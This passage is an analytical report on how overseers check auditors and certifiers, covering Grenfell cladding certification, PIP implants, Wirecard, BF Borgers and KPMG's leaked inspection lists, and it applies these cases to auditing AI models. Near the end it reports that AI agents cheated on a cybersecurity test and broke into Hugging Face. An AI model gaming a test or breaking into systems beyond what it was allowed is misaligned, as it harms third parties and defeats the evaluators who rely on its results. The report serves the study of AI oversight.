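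The BBA did even less before certifying K15, an insulation board made by Kingspan, in October 2008. It did not assess how Kingspan made the board, how it had been tested or how it behaved in a fire. The certificate gave K15 a Class 0 rating although no test data supported it. It also advised designers of buildings above 18 metres to consult Kingspan, which in effect let the manufacturer approve its own product for the riskiest uses. For some years, nobody at the BBA had real expertise in assessing how materials burn.

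Both manufacturers deceived the BBA, but the inquiry concluded that robust processes at the BBA would have prevented this. It attributed the problem to the BBA's need to attract customers, which made the BBA willing to accept wording that manufacturers proposed.

### What UKAS examined, and how often

UKAS visited the BBA every year, and UKAS's rules required it to assess each accredited activity at least once every four years. The BBA issued certificates in 13 product categories. UKAS assessed one of these, wall and cladding products, only once between 2008 and 2016, in 2009.

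During its visits, UKAS mostly checked whether the BBA had followed its procedures, but the BBA had written little of them down. In each category, staff were supposed to repeat the steps behind an earlier model certificate, known as the "Leader". The BBA recorded those steps only in its contracts with manufacturers, and the contract for Reynobond just listed topics such as "behaviour under fire". An assessor who compared the file with the contract could see that someone had considered fire, but not which tests the BBA should have asked for. The inquiry found no evidence that UKAS had ever critically examined how the BBA produced a Leader certificate.

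UKAS also accredited the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that tested whole wall systems by setting fire to them. UKAS planned to watch one of these tests every year from 2011 to 2016. It watched only one, in 2016, and has no record of watching any between 2008 and 2011. At the 2016 test, its assessors found that BRE had no formal written procedure for these tests, although UKAS had accredited BRE to carry them out since 2002.

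A more serious problem arose at BRE in May 2014, when it retested a wall system for Celotex, which made the insulation later used at Grenfell. The system had failed in February, and Celotex had since added magnesium oxide boards that BRE's report did not mention. The inquiry found that the manager of BRE's test hall knew about the boards and had advised Celotex on how to improve its system. BRE had never trained him in independence or impartiality. Celotex had not yet supplied drawings of the new wall, and the manager drafted the report using the drawings from February. An assessor at the test could have asked for the current drawings without knowing anything about fire. With one visit a year, UKAS would probably have been there on a different day, but the boards would have been harder to conceal if BRE had needed to produce drawings before every test.

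UKAS noticed that BRE was bad at auditing itself, which mattered because UKAS could review only a sample of BRE's work. In 2012 UKAS threatened not to renew BRE's accreditation unless BRE brought its internal audits under control. BRE satisfied UKAS at the next visit and improved somewhat in 2013. The assessors found delays again in 2014 and 2015, and in 2015 also found that BRE had not recorded some of its faulty work as faulty. UKAS accepted a remedy for each fault but never made BRE investigate why its audits kept going wrong.

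UKAS also relied on certifiers to report their own serious errors, or at least to record them where an assessor could find them. In 2014 the BBA learned of a very serious misstatement about fire performance in its K15 certificate. It did not tell UKAS or record the error. UKAS rarely made unannounced visits, so a certifier that wanted to hide a problem usually had time to prepare.

The inquiry blamed these failures mainly on misplaced trust and did not attribute them to a shortage of assessors. But UKAS seems to have given fire too little attention. Only one of its technical committees dealt with construction. For years before the disaster, that committee worked mainly on infrastructure such as roads and bridges, and after 2000 it did not consider fire testing or the fire safety of building products. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, it similarly had very few specialists in how pilots react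 to warnings.

### A second look at the same file

After the fire, UKAS assessors visited the BBA in July and August 2017 to examine the full history of the Reynobond certificate since 2008. They knew that someone had written to UKAS alleging that the certificate was out of date and that the BBA lacked competence.

In July they required two corrections. One concerned the use of the panels above 18 metres and included removing a picture of a tall building from the certificate's front page. The other was to update the manufacturer's name. The BBA had already found both errors and arranged to fix them.

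The assessors also reported that test data supported the certificate's statements. They missed that Arconic's fire test certificates covered only riveted panels. They did not question correspondence in the file from 2007, in which an Arconic manager negotiated the certificate's wording with the BBA. They noted that Arconic had failed to answer the BBA's requests for information between 2013 and 2015, but did not ask why the BBA had still kept the certificate in force. They assessed the competence of two people who had reviewed the certificate, but recorded nothing about the competence of the two who had worked on the original.

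The lead assessor had worked on BBA certificates until 2012. When UKAS made its only assessment of the cladding category, in 2009, it examined his work. He had also worked for the man who gave technical approval to the Reynobond certificate. The appointment followed UKAS policy, which allowed former employees to assess a certifier after two years, but the inquiry called it unwise. People who understand cladding certificates have often worked for a company that issues them, but UKAS could at least have chosen a lead assessor who had not been at the BBA during the years under review.

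More frequent visits would not have corrected this. UKAS's assessors had a disaster to explain and the right file for the right product, but they still found almost nothing significant. The fault they missed was visible in the documents, unlike the one in Marlow's audit.

UKAS was no firmer with BRE. In October 2020, Kingspan told BRE that it was withdrawing several test reports because the K15 tested did not represent the product it was selling. The trade press soon reported this, but UKAS learned of it only in March 2021, when a manager came across an article. UKAS then sent its fire testing specialist to BRE. He found no evidence that BRE had run the tests incorrectly, but he found weak records and internal audits, and recommended considering suspension if the next assessment found the same faults. BRE objected. UKAS withdrew his report without consulting him, issued a milder version and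 then withdrew that too, leaving all criticism to the next routine assessment. He carried out that assessment in the summer and made many adverse findings. By then the discussion was about BRE's current performance, and nobody made BRE explain its earlier record.

Part of the reason may be that UKAS had few ways to apply pressure. Its only sanctions were suspending or withdrawing accreditation, and a certifier in a voluntary scheme could respond by giving up its accreditation. When UKAS suspended an accreditation, it kept the reasons confidential. A critical public report would have been stronger than a private complaint but less severe than ending a laboratory's business in a field, but UKAS's own contract terms ruled that out.

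### UKAS's response and the government's plan

UKAS told the inquiry that its dealings with the BBA and BRE showed a need for improvement. It has changed its contracts so that confidentiality no longer applies to fraud or to health and safety risks. Its other reforms come under a programme called PACE. The evidence published by the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) includes a job description for a construction accreditation specialist. In a short statement on the inquiry's report, UKAS said it had implemented the important lessons it had learned and would continue this work.

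The UK government's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) calls on UKAS to do more to show that the PACE changes have been effective, and to address the criticism that it was too trusting. This is reasonable, because a list of new procedures is the kind of evidence that misled UKAS about the BBA. To show that its assessments have improved, UKAS could have a second team assess some of the same certifiers without knowing the first team's findings.

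A British certifier of building products now needs official approval only for products that fall under mandatory standards, and that approval rests on UKAS's assessment. Under the government's plan, every British certifier in the sector will need a licence from the national regulator for construction products. UKAS accreditation will count as evidence for a licence but will not be enough alone. The regulator will also review UKAS's performance and set up a board to monitor it. UKAS is to carry out more audits of certifiers, including unannounced and randomly chosen inspections, and to publish more about what it finds.

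The inquiry wanted the regulator itself to assess products and issue certificates. The government accepted this only in principle. Private certifiers will keep the work, and the regulator will have a reserve power to assess a product itself where it has specific safety concerns. The state will need far fewer staff this way, but the arrangement also adds another guardian above one that failed, which Shapiro described as the usual response. Unlike UKAS, the regulator can test products on the market, so it does not have to rely entirely on a certifier's files.

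Even that requires somewhere to test them. The UK government reports that its regulators compete with private companies for laboratory time, which delays their work. It wants new public testing capacity, possibly including a national facility, but this depends on future spending reviews. Inside Housing's *Government plans to legislate for 'consistent' data standards* reports that the wider single construction regulator, which will take over these duties, is due to start work from 2028. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) shows that the government had completed nine of the inquiry's 28 recommendations on the construction industry by 10 September 2026.

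The BBA has changed as well. Its chief executive, who took over in 2020, said on the BBA's website that it had invested heavily in staff and in more systematic, digital working methods. Written, consistent steps would give UKAS something definite to check. He also listed a better experience for clients among the improvements, though the inquiry had identified too much concern for clients as the weakness.

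### Implants filled with the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, told its certifier that it filled its breast implants with silicone gel approved for medical use, but it filled many of them with cheaper industrial silicone. Up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. A court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison (Medical Xpress, 2015).

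The certifier was the German company TÜV Rheinland, a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014), the fraud lasted until 2010 because nobody tested the implants in a laboratory and notified bodies always announced their audits in advance. The law already allowed surprise audits of manufacturers, but notified bodies had never used that power. The Commission had moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003 to strengthen control over them, but notified bodies kept announcing their audits.

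The French health regulator eventually uncovered the problem from medical reports, which showed an unusually high rate of implants rupturing soon after surgery, even though doctors seem to have reported only some of the cases. It withdrew the implants in March 2010. An EU scientific committee later found no convincing medical reason to remove intact PIP implants, so the harm was probably smaller than many women had feared, but the certificate had not protected them from a filling that nobody had approved.

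TÜV Rheinland called the fraud "undetectable", according to Medical Xpress (2018). It may have been undetectable to an auditor who arrived on an agreed date and read documents that PIP had prepared. A laboratory could have compared gel from a finished implant with the approved material, and a surprise visit might have found unapproved silicone in PIP's stores. Either check could still have missed the fraud, because PIP may not have used industrial silicone all the time.

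The certifier may still have done what the law required. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records, as TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* points out. French criminal courts treated the certifier as a victim of the fraud. The civil courts disagreed about its liability. A lower court ordered it to pay women €3,000 each in provisional compensation, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest court ruled against it in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal cleared it of liability towards many of the plaintiffs, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021).

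The 2017 ruling may matter more to an oversight body than the question of compensation. A national authority that checked whether TÜV Rheinland had met its general duties could have read every file, found them in order and approved the certifier again. More staff would not have changed that result unless the authority also expected certifiers to test some implants.

### Joint inspections of certifiers

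Before the scandal, each member state designated and monitored its own certifiers, called notified bodies. The European Commission found significant differences in how well states did this and in how thoroughly the certifiers worked. In February 2012 it agreed a plan with the member states under which joint teams from the Commission and several countries would assess each certifier, so that a lenient national authority would not do so alone.

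The European Commission counts 25 such assessments in 23 countries between January 2013 and November 2014, when participation was voluntary. A regulation made joint assessments mandatory from late 2013. Some certifiers could not prove that the people assessing devices were suitably qualified and experienced, according to Clinica's *EU notified body joint assessments*. A visitor can find this basic fault by reading staff records, but the national authorities had either missed it or accepted it for years.

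FDAnews' *Report Shows Strides in Implementing EU Joint Action Plan on Devices* reported that the teams had completed five mandatory assessments by April 2014, and that one had led to a negative decision. Five assessments are too few to estimate how many certifiers were unfit, but the negative decision shows that the new inspectors were prepared to fail one. The arrangement also suits small authorities, since an expert from one country can help judge certifiers in several others. Accreditors who assess one another get a similar benefit, though Strulovici's objection that colleagues may protect each other applies to both arrangements. The Commission officials on the teams should reduce that risk, because they have no certifiers of their own to protect.

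It is less clear whether certifiers changed what they did at factories. According to WiredGov's *Restoring confidence in medical devices* (2014), certifiers told the Commission in June 2014 that they had begun surprise audits or were about to, but nobody had reliable figures on how many they had made or how effective they were. In the same announcement, the Commission called the plan a success and claimed that consumers were safer. It could count its own visits to certifiers much more easily than it could find out whether another manufacturer like PIP was still in business.

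### More certifiers and a longer queue

In 2017 the EU replaced its medical device rules with stricter ones that required certifiers to apply for designation again. By 2020, member states had designated only 18 certifiers for most kinds of device. This table uses figures from *Medical Device Survey 2023* (2024) by Team-NB, the certifiers' association. The applications and certificates are running totals for Team-NB's members, who made up most of the designated certifiers.

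| Year | Designated certifiers | Applications received | Certificates issued | Applications without a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 | 1,481 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 | 3,774 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 | 7,176 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 | 9,666 |

The number of certifiers more than doubled in three years, but the number of applications without a certificate grew more than sixfold. Stricter designation probably contributed by keeping certifiers out of the market at the start. The number also grew because manufacturers had to have existing products certified again and each application had to meet tougher requirements. Some of the 9,666 applications without a certificate will have failed or been withdrawn, so not all of them were waiting.

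Diagnostic tests, such as blood tests for infections, come under a separate regulation. The number of certifiers designated for these tests rose from four in 2020 to 13 in 2024, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025). The gap between applications and certificates for them peaked at 811 in 2023 and fell to 640 in 2024. A market can apparently recover from stricter admission of certifiers, but this one took several years.

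AI has far fewer auditors to lose. The New York bill would allow frontier developers to hire only accredited verifiers from 2029. If the state office had accredited just two by then, developers would have to wait, and the legislature would come under pressure to postpone the deadline or relax the standard. Illinois avoids this shortage by letting developers decide who is competent, but that excludes almost nobody. An oversight body could approve firms provisionally at first and closely re-check their first audits, but it would then need the most staff in its early years, when it is likely to have the fewest.

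Lenient oversight does not guarantee enough certifiers either. Britain already has too few, and its new licences have not yet begun. No British certifier can assess some building products that legally need an outside assessment, and the UK government says waiting times in other areas are unacceptably high. It will therefore continue to recognise assessments by EU certifiers, who will not need the new British licence and whom the British regulator does not oversee. The products will still have to meet British law.

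### Looking at the product as well as the file

Accreditation covers a certifier's competence, and the UK government points out that the accreditor's role does not include deciding whether building products are safe. A tower block resident might reasonably assume that it does, since the purpose of the chain from manufacturer to certifier to accreditor was to keep unsafe panels off the building.

UKAS failed partly at its own, narrower job. It skipped assessments that its rules required and overlooked contradictions in a file it had made a special visit to read. Better management could correct both problems. But the PIP case suggests that even an accreditor that followed all its rules could approve a certifier with good procedures and wrong results. The only way to find out whether the results are right is to test a few of the products the certifier has passed.

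Suppose an accreditor of AI auditors assessed Marlow, which tested the wrong version of Tern's model. The accreditor would ask whether Marlow had a procedure for confirming the version. Marlow might well have one, with a signed form to show that its staff had followed it. If the accreditor instead asked the model 40 of the 200 questions with its safeguards off, it would expect about 12 right answers if Marlow's score of 62 was correct, and about 22 if the true score was 110. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

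That check would take much less work than repeating the whole audit, but it would be harder to arrange than a test of a building product or an implant. A regulator can buy a cladding panel and send it to a laboratory without telling the manufacturer, but only Tern can supply a version of its model with the safeguards off. The accreditor would therefore need Tern's cooperation or a legal right to demand access.

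## How have failing financial auditors escaped their overseers?

Overseers of financial auditors have powers that UKAS lacked. They can fine an auditor or ban it from taking new clients, and the PCAOB publishes much of what its inspectors find. Even so, the German payments company Wirecard kept passing its audits while reporting money that did not exist. The American audit firm BF Borgers sold faked audits to hundreds of companies, and KPMG learned in advance which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect.

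### Wirecard and the panel that needed permission

Wirecard processed card payments, and in 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. On 22 June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in accounts in the Philippines was missing, and it filed for insolvency within days. Its auditor was EY, one of the four largest accountancy firms.

Germany checked the accounts of listed companies in two stages after the auditor had finished. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body, first examined a selection of accounts each year. BaFin, the state's financial regulator, stepped in if a company refused to cooperate or disputed FREP's findings, or if BaFin had substantial doubts about FREP's work. A separate office, APAS, oversaw the auditors. FREP examined the company's own accounts, whereas the PCAOB's inspectors work from the auditor's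 file. In principle, FREP's approach is better for catching an auditor's mistakes, but FREP could examine the accounts only with the company's consent.

FREP had the equivalent of 14.7 full-time examiners and about €6.2 million a year to cover 548 companies, according to *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. DW's *Wirecard overseen by 'only one' German regulatory staffer* (2020) cited a newspaper report that a single employee worked on the Wirecard case. ESMA describes a team of five, in which two people did most of the work alongside other examinations and three voted on the result. The newspaper may have counted only the lead examiner.

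ESMA nevertheless rated FREP's staffing as adequate, because its examiners had 26 years of experience on average and there were enough of them for normal work. But FREP could not expand its staff when a case was abnormal. Wirecard later hired KPMG to investigate the allegations against it, and FREP estimated that this took 40 people six months and cost €10 million. If those 40 worked full time, that was about 4,400 working days, more than FREP's whole staff could work in a year. KPMG still could not confirm that €1 billion in foreign accounts existed.

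Giving FREP better powers would have cost much less than 40 investigators. The missing money was supposed to be in bank accounts, and a bank can confirm whether an account exists, but FREP had no authority to ask one. It could question only the company's legal representatives and the contacts they named, and it could speak to the auditor only if the company agreed. FREP pointed out that if top managers were committing the fraud, they would probably give it false documents. CAISI is in a similar position because its agreements with AI developers are voluntary.

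FREP also missed chances to find errors in Wirecard's accounts. It examined the 2014 accounts between April 2015 and December 2016 and found none. ESMA thought FREP had ignored important parts of the business and should have been more sceptical of Wirecard when whistleblowers and journalists made allegations during the examination. FREP did not select Wirecard again between 2016 and 2018, although the *Financial Times* and others had raised doubts about its accounting. BaFin requested a new examination in February 2019, but BaFin and FREP did not extend it to Wirecard's business with outside partners until October. The press had alleged that sales in that business were fictitious. A BaFin spokeswoman told BNN Bloomberg that BaFin asked several times for a report and did not get one. By the time FREP found errors in the accounts, Wirecard had admitted that the money was missing.

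FREP and BaFin both accuse ESMA of judging with hindsight. German press coverage of Wirecard was largely favourable at the time, and FREP notes that the prosecutors' chief witness said Wirecard's managers decided on the fraud only in late 2015. If that is right, there was much less to find in the 2014 accounts. The hindsight defence is weaker for 2019, when BaFin already had specific allegations and had ordered an examination.

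Each body also relied on the other to act, much like Sagan's guards, who relax because others are on duty. BaFin left press monitoring largely to FREP, which had a committee for it. FREP thought that BaFin could have taken over the case if it suspected fraud. BaFin replied that FREP never raised the possibility, and that FREP was also responsible for examining suspected fraud. The two had discussed fraud at a meeting in October 2015 but came away with different understandings of what they had agreed. Confidentiality rules made this worse, since FREP gave BaFin too little information to judge whether FREP's examinations were sound.

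BaFin acted faster against Wirecard's critics. In 2019 it banned investors for two months from increasing their bets against the company's shares, and filed a criminal complaint against several of those investors and a *Financial Times* journalist. *What are the wider supervisory implications of the Wirecard case?* (Langenbucher, Leuz and colleagues, 2020) argues that such investors and whistleblowers are important sources of information about fraud. Although Langenbucher sat on BaFin's supervisory board, the study concludes that every line of defence failed, from Wirecard's internal controls to BaFin. It recommends giving BaFin forensic powers and reducing bodies like FREP to an optional, supporting role. The government moved to end its contract with FREP, and BaFin took over FREP's work in 2022.

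### The overseer's shares and the auditor's fine

Ralf Bose headed APAS, the office that oversaw EY. He told a parliamentary committee that he had bought Wirecard shares on 28 April 2020 and sold them on 20 May. Accounting Today reports that he sold at a loss, and that APAS turned its preliminary review of EY's Wirecard audits into a full investigation while he held the shares. The government relieved him of his duties. Reuters found no evidence that he had broken any rules, which suggests that the rules were too weak. BaFin's staff had also traded the shares, and in January 2021 BaFin reported one employee to prosecutors on suspicion of insider trading, according to Rappler (2021).

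Banning inspectors from owning shares in companies whose auditors are under review would take almost no staff. An AI oversight body would need a wider ban, because an inspector could own shares in a developer, its main investor or its chip supplier.

APAS punished EY in April 2023, almost three years after Wirecard's insolvency. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on listed companies and other public-interest entities as new audit clients. EY kept its existing clients. Five current and former EY auditors faced fines of between €23,000 and €300,000, according to Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits*. The ban probably cost EY more than the fine, which was tiny for a firm of its size.

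The Irish Times (2023) reported that APAS did not formally decide at the time whether EY had acted deliberately or carelessly. A year later, people familiar with the investigation told The Irish Times (2024) that APAS considered the audits at least negligent, and in some cases grossly negligent, but had not established criminal intent. EY was relieved, because a finding of intent could have exposed it to unlimited claims for damages. An investigation this slow would be even less useful in AI, where a developer may have replaced the model several times before the auditor's case ends.

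### BF Borgers failed inspection after inspection

The PCAOB easily detected bad work at BF Borgers. In 2019 its inspectors reviewed nine of the Colorado firm's audits and found that in eight of them the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Two years later they reviewed ten, and all ten failed. Between the two inspections, the firm grew from 80 listed clients to 168.

PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) describes how the firm coped with the extra work. One partner was responsible for 147 audits in a year, and an inspector needs no great expertise in accounting to see that one person cannot properly lead that many. Two people did the compulsory second review on about 96% of the firm's audits, and neither appeared to know enough to do it. They signed off files under the initials "DA" through an account that other staff could also use, so the files did not show who had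 reviewed them.

Investors could not read this for at least a year, because the PCAOB has to keep such criticisms private while the firm tries to fix the problems. The PCAOB published the failed audits sooner, but some clients seem not to have minded. Trump Media, the social media company mostly owned by Donald Trump, kept BF Borgers when its shares began trading in March 2024. By then, the firm was the eighth-largest auditor of public companies by number of clients, according to Beyoud, White and Iacone (2024), in *Accounting Firm For Trump Media Has Audit Deficiency History*.

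On 3 May 2024, the SEC (2024) permanently banned BF Borgers and its owner from practising before it, after finding that the firm's staff had copied papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new work. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner accepted the ban and agreed to pay $14 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

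| Date | What the overseers found or did |
|---|---|
| 2019 | PCAOB finds serious faults in eight of nine audits |
| 2021 | PCAOB finds serious faults in ten of ten |
| May 2022 | PCAOB bars one of the firm's former directors for at least two years |
| December 2022 | PCAOB completes its report on the 2021 inspection |
| December 2023 | Canada's audit regulator stops the firm from taking new clients there |
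| May 2024 | SEC bans the firm and its owner |

The SEC's case covered more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023, after the 2019 inspection. That is about 50 filings a month, and at least three-quarters of them relied on audits or reviews that broke the PCAOB's standards. Each month of delay let at least 37 more of these filings into the market. Investors needed someone to act on what the PCAOB already knew, which more inspections would only have confirmed.

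The PCAOB had reasons for caution. A failed inspection does not prove fraud, and other busy firms also had terrible results. Beyoud and colleagues report that in 2022, inspectors found serious faults in 80% of the audits they reviewed at Withum Smith+Brown and 66% at BDO. If the PCAOB had closed every firm with figures like these, thousands of companies might have had to look for new auditors at once. When the SEC closed BF Borgers, 369 clients had filings that relied on the firm's work, and the law firm Debevoise (2024) expected investors to try to sue some of those clients.

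Canada's audit regulator, CPAB, inspected two of BF Borgers's files in 2023 and found 19 significant problems, according to its *Enforcement Report* (2024). By December it had barred the firm from accepting new Canadian clients until the firm improved. A similar limit in the United States after the 2019 inspection would have stopped the firm from doubling in size, without forcing any client to leave or waiting for proof of fraud. An AI oversight body could write such a limit into its licences, so that an auditor that failed most of its re-checks would automatically have to stop taking new clients.

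### KPMG learns which audits will be inspected

KPMG used leaked PCAOB inspection lists to do better in inspections without improving its audits. After poor inspection results, the firm hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB in 2015, and he brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the inspectors had chosen. Cynthia Holder followed him from the PCAOB to KPMG. She obtained later lists from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and wanted a job at KPMG. In 2016 KPMG staff used a list to go back over the chosen files before the inspectors saw them.

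The scheme ended in early 2017, after a KPMG partner who had received a tip reported it. KPMG informed the regulators and dismissed five partners, including the head of its US audit practice. In June 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle the matter and a separate case of its auditors cheating on internal training exams.

A sample that has leaked can be worse than no sample. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits, 200 of them bad, and inspectors choose 50 at random. They would expect to find about ten bad audits and correctly estimate that a fifth of the firm's work is bad. But if the firm sees the list and repairs eight of those ten files, the inspectors find only two and estimate 4%. The only benefit is the eight repaired files. The other 192 bad audits remain, while the inspectors send their staff to other firms and investors trust this firm's work. Without a sample, the overseer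 would at least know that it couldn't judge the firm.

A small AI oversight body would have few people who could leak its plans, but if it re-checked three audits a year, one careless conversation could reveal which three. Wada's motive would also be common among its staff.

Prosecutors charged six people, four of whom pleaded guilty. In March 2019 a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, who had been in charge of audit quality at KPMG, of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months. But in December 2022 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about leaks from a government health agency, that a regulator's confidential plans are not "property" under the fraud laws. Wada's and Middendorf's convictions had depended on treating such plans as property, and they were thrown out. A law that creates an AI oversight body should therefore make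 it a specific offence to leak or use its inspection plans.

### Pressure on the overseers in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned that July at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members.

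The SEC cut the PCAOB chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42% alongside the PCAOB's 2026 budget. The yearly fee that funds most of its work fell by 18.4%, to $306 million, CFO Dive reports. Staff costs make up about three-quarters of the budget, according to Thomson Reuters, so a much deeper cut would mean losing inspectors. The PCAOB was already shrinking its staff, and in May the *Financial Times* reported that it was considering deep cuts.

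The PCAOB's critics have a reasonable case. Peirce (2023), an SEC commissioner, objected that the board's 2024 budget would be 41% higher than its 2019 budget, although inspectors were still finding serious faults in about 40% of the audits they reviewed. She doubted that more money would solve the problem. *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (Atkins, 2026) called the latest cut a first step in returning the board to its core mission, which Atkins still considers crucial. He had objected to the board's pay since his time as a commissioner in the 2000s, when its chair earned more than $600,000 a year.

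The BF Borgers case supports part of this argument, because the PCAOB had enough money to find the firm's failures and still did not stop it. But a smaller budget would not have made the PCAOB act sooner. Peirce's figure is also hard to interpret, since inspectors who look harder will find more faults even if the audits are no worse. The Gujarat experiment and DeFond and Lennox's study suggest that auditors respond to checking, which is a reason to be careful about cutting it.

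Britain has abandoned its plan for a stronger audit regulator. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, an official review recommended replacing the Financial Reporting Council with a new Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, which would have had stronger legal powers, including over company directors who are not accountants. Successive governments supported the idea, and the current government promised a draft bill in July 2024. It dropped the bill in January 2026, and the Financial Reporting Council continues with its existing powers.

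### Better audits or gentler inspectors?

In August 2026 the PCAOB published remarkably good inspection results for the "Big Four" firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that inspectors found serious faults in only 8% of the audits they reviewed in 2025, compared with 20% in 2024 and 26% in each of the two years before. EY improved the most, from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. Inspectors reviewed about 64 audits at each firm, so luck is very unlikely to explain the improvement.

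The firms may have improved. Their results had been getting better before the new board arrived, but if that trend had continued, the 2025 figure would have been between 14% and 17%. The PCAOB published a staff study explaining the previous year's improvement but did not publish one for 2025.

The inspectors, or the people above them, may also have become more lenient. An audit firm can challenge a draft finding before the board and then ask the SEC to review the final report. Last year the reports on all four firms carried the same date, but this year those on Deloitte and KPMG are dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that the board removed some of the findings, but calls this speculation. It also quotes the law firm King & Spalding, which advised in July that there had never been a better time for audit firms to challenge findings.

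The PCAOB still found serious faults at BDO, a smaller firm, in ten of the 29 audits it reviewed in 2025 (PCAOB, 2026). That rate of about 34% is roughly half of BDO's in 2022 but four times that of the Big Four. The gap could mean that inspectors were as strict as ever and the Big Four had improved, or that only the largest firms had the influence to get findings removed.

The law keeps the draft reports secret, so outsiders cannot compare them with the final ones. The board committees that hire auditors can ask their own audit firm for its draft and any objections it made, and Congress could probably demand them too. Those papers would show whether anyone had removed findings, but checking whether the inspectors had looked as hard as before would take a second team working from the same files.

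## Why are AI evaluations hard to re-check?

A second team can re-check most of a financial audit years later. If a company reported €1 billion in a bank account on 31 December, the balance on that date will not change, and the bank can still confirm or deny it from its own records three years later. The auditor also has to keep its working papers for that time. Some evidence disappears, such as the stock in a warehouse on the day someone counted it.

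An AI evaluation measures how one version of a model behaved under particular conditions on the days of the test. To repeat it, an oversight body has to recreate those conditions, and the developer controls most of them.

### What an inspector would have to recreate

Suppose an inspector wants to repeat Marlow's test of Tern's model nine months later.

| What the inspector needs | Why it may be missing |
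|---|---|
| The same model version | Tern has updated or withdrawn the model, or gave Marlow a trial version that it never released |
| The same access | Tern agreed to switch off the safeguards for Marlow alone, and only during the test |
| The same tools | Tern has changed the software that lets the model run code or search files |
| The same prompts | Marlow has rewritten its questions, or keeps them secret so that developers cannot train models on them |
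| Enough computing | Tern paid for it under a contract that has ended |
| The logs | They stayed on Tern's machines, or nobody kept them |

An inspector who repeats an evaluation and gets a different score may have found a flaw in the original audit, or may have tested a different version of the model. Versions can differ even before release. In survey answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early copies of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. A result from an early copy may not hold for the model that customers use. After release, Brundage and colleagues warn, an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it.

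The evaluator's access is just as hard to recreate. When the nonprofit evaluator METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it a version of the model without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its coding tool (METR, 2026). An inspector with an ordinary customer account could not have repeated that test.

Even a perfect reconstruction of the evaluation might produce a different score, because a model can answer the same question differently by chance, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out. The inspector would need several runs to learn how much the score normally varies.

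Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. Marlow's claim about Tern was fragile once Marlow threw away the model's answers.

### Six days at OpenAI

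In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

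Three people on site for six days is 18 working days, compared with the earlier estimate of 200 days to re-perform a single assessment. However, the researchers may also have done much of their work elsewhere.

The three researchers had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgment and reliability significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing important details. The researchers stand by their findings, and the limits they published show future inspectors where to look. But a second team would need the same transcripts to find what the agents missed, and OpenAI controls access to those transcripts.

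Evaluators commonly face short deadlines. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers demanding "razor-thin" turnaround times. An evaluator in a hurry will probably document less, which makes the work harder to check later.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has tried to set minimum conditions for this work in its standard *AEF-1* (Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues, 2025), which covers access, resources and independence. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need to be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to examine its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat their tests, and enough time to be thorough. They should also control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how the results are presented.

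Evaluators complete a checklist on whether they met these conditions. The checklist would help an inspector see at once that an evaluator had, say, no access to the model's internals, but it would not give the inspector the same access as the evaluator. Adan and colleagues treat the ability to repeat tests as a separate condition of independence.

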